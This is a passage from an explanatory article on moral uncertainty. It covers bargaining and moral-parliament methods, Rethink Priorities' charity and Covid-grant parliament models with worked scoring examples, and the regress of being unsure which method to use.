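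This method works less well when the choice can't be divided. Suppose you have 10 per cent credence in a theory on which you should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either holding a lottery, with a 10 per cent chance that you push, or choosing the option most likely to win it. One of them finds the lottery plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

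### Which decisions belong together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of a different problem is Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also spend $1 million either on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian view and a common-sense view:

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian view | Common-sense view |
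|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the delegates bargain over both decisions together, they let the two die and reduce the risk of extinction, which is worth 9 on both views. If they bargain over each decision separately, neither side has anything to trade, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin each time, which has an expected value of 0 on both views. Jenny could avoid the problem by bargaining over every decision she will ever make at once, but nobody can do that.

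Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the money together, so she should. This gives the right answer here, but what a person is permitted to do would still depend on whether two choices happened to come up at the same time.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the Nash solution captures why people like to split donations. The solution treats Grace's 40–60 split as exactly as good as a lottery in which the charity has a 40 per cent chance of getting the whole million. Most people who want to split their money would not be as happy with the lottery.

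In their 2019 draft, they tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of MEC, which normalises the theories' values, for example by giving them equal variance. Like bargaining, that version doesn't need independent comparisons between theories. Bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but not immune to it, because a theory in which you have little credence can still dominate the decision if the disagreement point favours it enough. In the paper published in 2024, they called it an open question which approach is better.

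### Rethink Priorities' working model

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built an online moral parliament that divides money between charitable projects. Its delegates represent worldviews, which combine a moral theory with attitudes to risk. The designers describe each worldview with weights from 0 to 1 that cover who matters, whether future people count, whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones, what makes an outcome good, and how much risk to take. They describe 19 hypothetical projects by how their benefits are distributed across the same categories, how large the benefits would be, and how likely each project is to succeed or backfire. The model combines these numbers into a score for each project under each worldview.

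A later version for public health, which Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, shows how the coding works. The "Rule of Rescue" worldview gives benefits to people alive now a weight of 1 and benefits to future people a weight of 0. The "Social Engineer" worldview weights present benefits at 0.25 and future benefits at 1. Vaccine research is coded as 10 per cent benefits now and 90 per cent later, so on this dimension it scores 0.1 under Rule of Rescue and (0.1 × 0.25) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.925 under Social Engineer. Antiviral drugs, whose benefits all come now, score 1 under Rule of Rescue and 0.25 under Social Engineer.

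### A parliament of effective altruists

Effective altruists try to find the ways of helping that do the most good. In a 2019 survey of them, about 67 per cent identified most with utilitarianism, 12 per cent with another form of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with deontology. Rethink Priorities gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarian worldviews, a quarter of them to negative utilitarians, who count only the avoidance of suffering. The parliament then divided a budget between nine projects, three each in global health and poverty, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks:

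| Method | How it decides | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | Catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Picks the division with the highest credence-weighted score | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Eliminates the weakest project until one has a majority | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Picks the division that most delegates find good enough | All three areas, with little for standard global health projects |
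| Moral marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares and allows deals | Nearly the same as the marketplace |

The same delegates would therefore give the whole budget to shrimp under one method and fund a wide range of projects under another. The result depends just as much on factual assumptions. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would warn the public about threats to human survival. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did badly under each method that Rethink Priorities reported. When the designers made its benefits ten times as large, it did well under MEC and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting.

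These results are not evidence about which real charities deserve money. The survey percentages are real, but they record the view each person identified with most, not how unsure people were. Rethink Priorities also had to decide how to turn those percentages into delegates. The projects and their scores are invented. The designers chose the default sizes of the benefits partly because they led to intuitive rankings, so a sensible-looking ranking does little to confirm the model.

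### Dividing a Covid grant

In the public-health version, six imaginary participants with an equal say divide a government grant among air filters in schools, mask enforcement, antiviral drugs, vaccine research and vaccine outreach. The participants are the rescuer, the engineer, a utilitarian, a libertarian, someone who wants to make up for past injustices, and someone who wants everyone to have the freedom and resources to flourish.

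| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| MEC | Everything to vaccine research |
| Borda count | Everything to vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and outreach |
| Maximin, which does the best it can for the least satisfied worldview | A very even division |
| Moral marketplace | Several projects, but nothing for mask rules |
| My Favourite Theory | No result, because the worldviews are tied |

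Only half the participants approved of the division that won the approval vote. The results also change if each additional dollar given to a project does less good than the last. Rethink Priorities reports in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* that, on this assumption, MEC gives only a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects, and maximin favours antivirals.

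To focus on moral disagreement, Clatterbuck and colleagues set all the scores themselves and gave every project the same overall size, which they call unrealistic. Some of their choices are surprising. Their utilitarian, for example, weights benefits to children at 0.42 and benefits to adults at 1, although utilitarians normally count everyone equally. This probably helps explain why another vote, on global health, slightly favoured treating adults for malaria over protecting children from it.

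### What the model does to deontology

The Kantian in Rethink Priorities' moral parliament gives full weight to humans and none to animals, cares about justice but not about pleasure or pain, puts avoiding harm far above doing good, and dislikes risk. A real Kantian might accept much of this list but object that it describes which results to want, when the moral question is how one may treat people. Rethink Priorities concedes that deontologists may care more about what is permissible than about value, and may behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament.

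In the health model, the libertarian gives autonomy a weight of 1 and general well-being a weight of 0.2. Enforcing mask rules rates −0.2 for autonomy and 1.2 for well-being, so it scores (1 × −0.2) + (0.2 × 1.2) = 0.04, compared with 0.36 for vaccine outreach. If the mask rules did ten times as much good, they would score 0.4 on this dimension and overtake outreach. But someone who thinks that forcing people to wear masks violates their rights wouldn't change their mind just because the policy worked better. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that an absolute prohibition shouldn't be a simple subtraction from a total, and suggest that Lazar's work on deontology and risk could lead to a better model.

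### Being unsure about the method

Grace now has several methods, which lead to different amounts for her family. If her doubts about moral theories should affect her decision, it seems her doubts about the methods should too. She would then need a further method for combining the first ones, which she could also doubt, and so on without end. Weatherson, who already thinks her moral doubts are irrelevant, argues that this regress defeats the project of finding rational rules for moral uncertainty.

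The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two answers. Sepielli argues that it may be more rational for people to take account of more of their doubts, even if they can never take account of all of them. Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that, under moderately strong assumptions, if a person goes far enough up the hierarchy, the methods they find credible will rank the options the same way. The person can then be certain which option is best while unsure which method is right.

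An example shows how such doubts could shrink. Suppose Grace should give the charity 40 per cent of her money according to one method and 100 per cent according to another. She considers combining them by taking the average, which is 70 per cent, or by giving the lower figure 60 per cent of the weight, which makes 64 per cent. If she is unsure which is better and combines these two answers in the same two ways, she gets 67 and 66.4 per cent. The gap has fallen from 60 percentage points to 6 and then to 0.6.

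This works because each rule is a compromise between the answers below it. If Grace were torn between always following the highest figure and always following the lowest, the gap would stay at 60 points however many steps she took. My Favourite Theory isn't a compromise either, so someone who takes it seriously at every level may never reach agreement. Sepielli's answer doesn't depend on agreement and allows Grace to give the money away after one or two steps, though she can't be sure that another step wouldn't have changed the amount.
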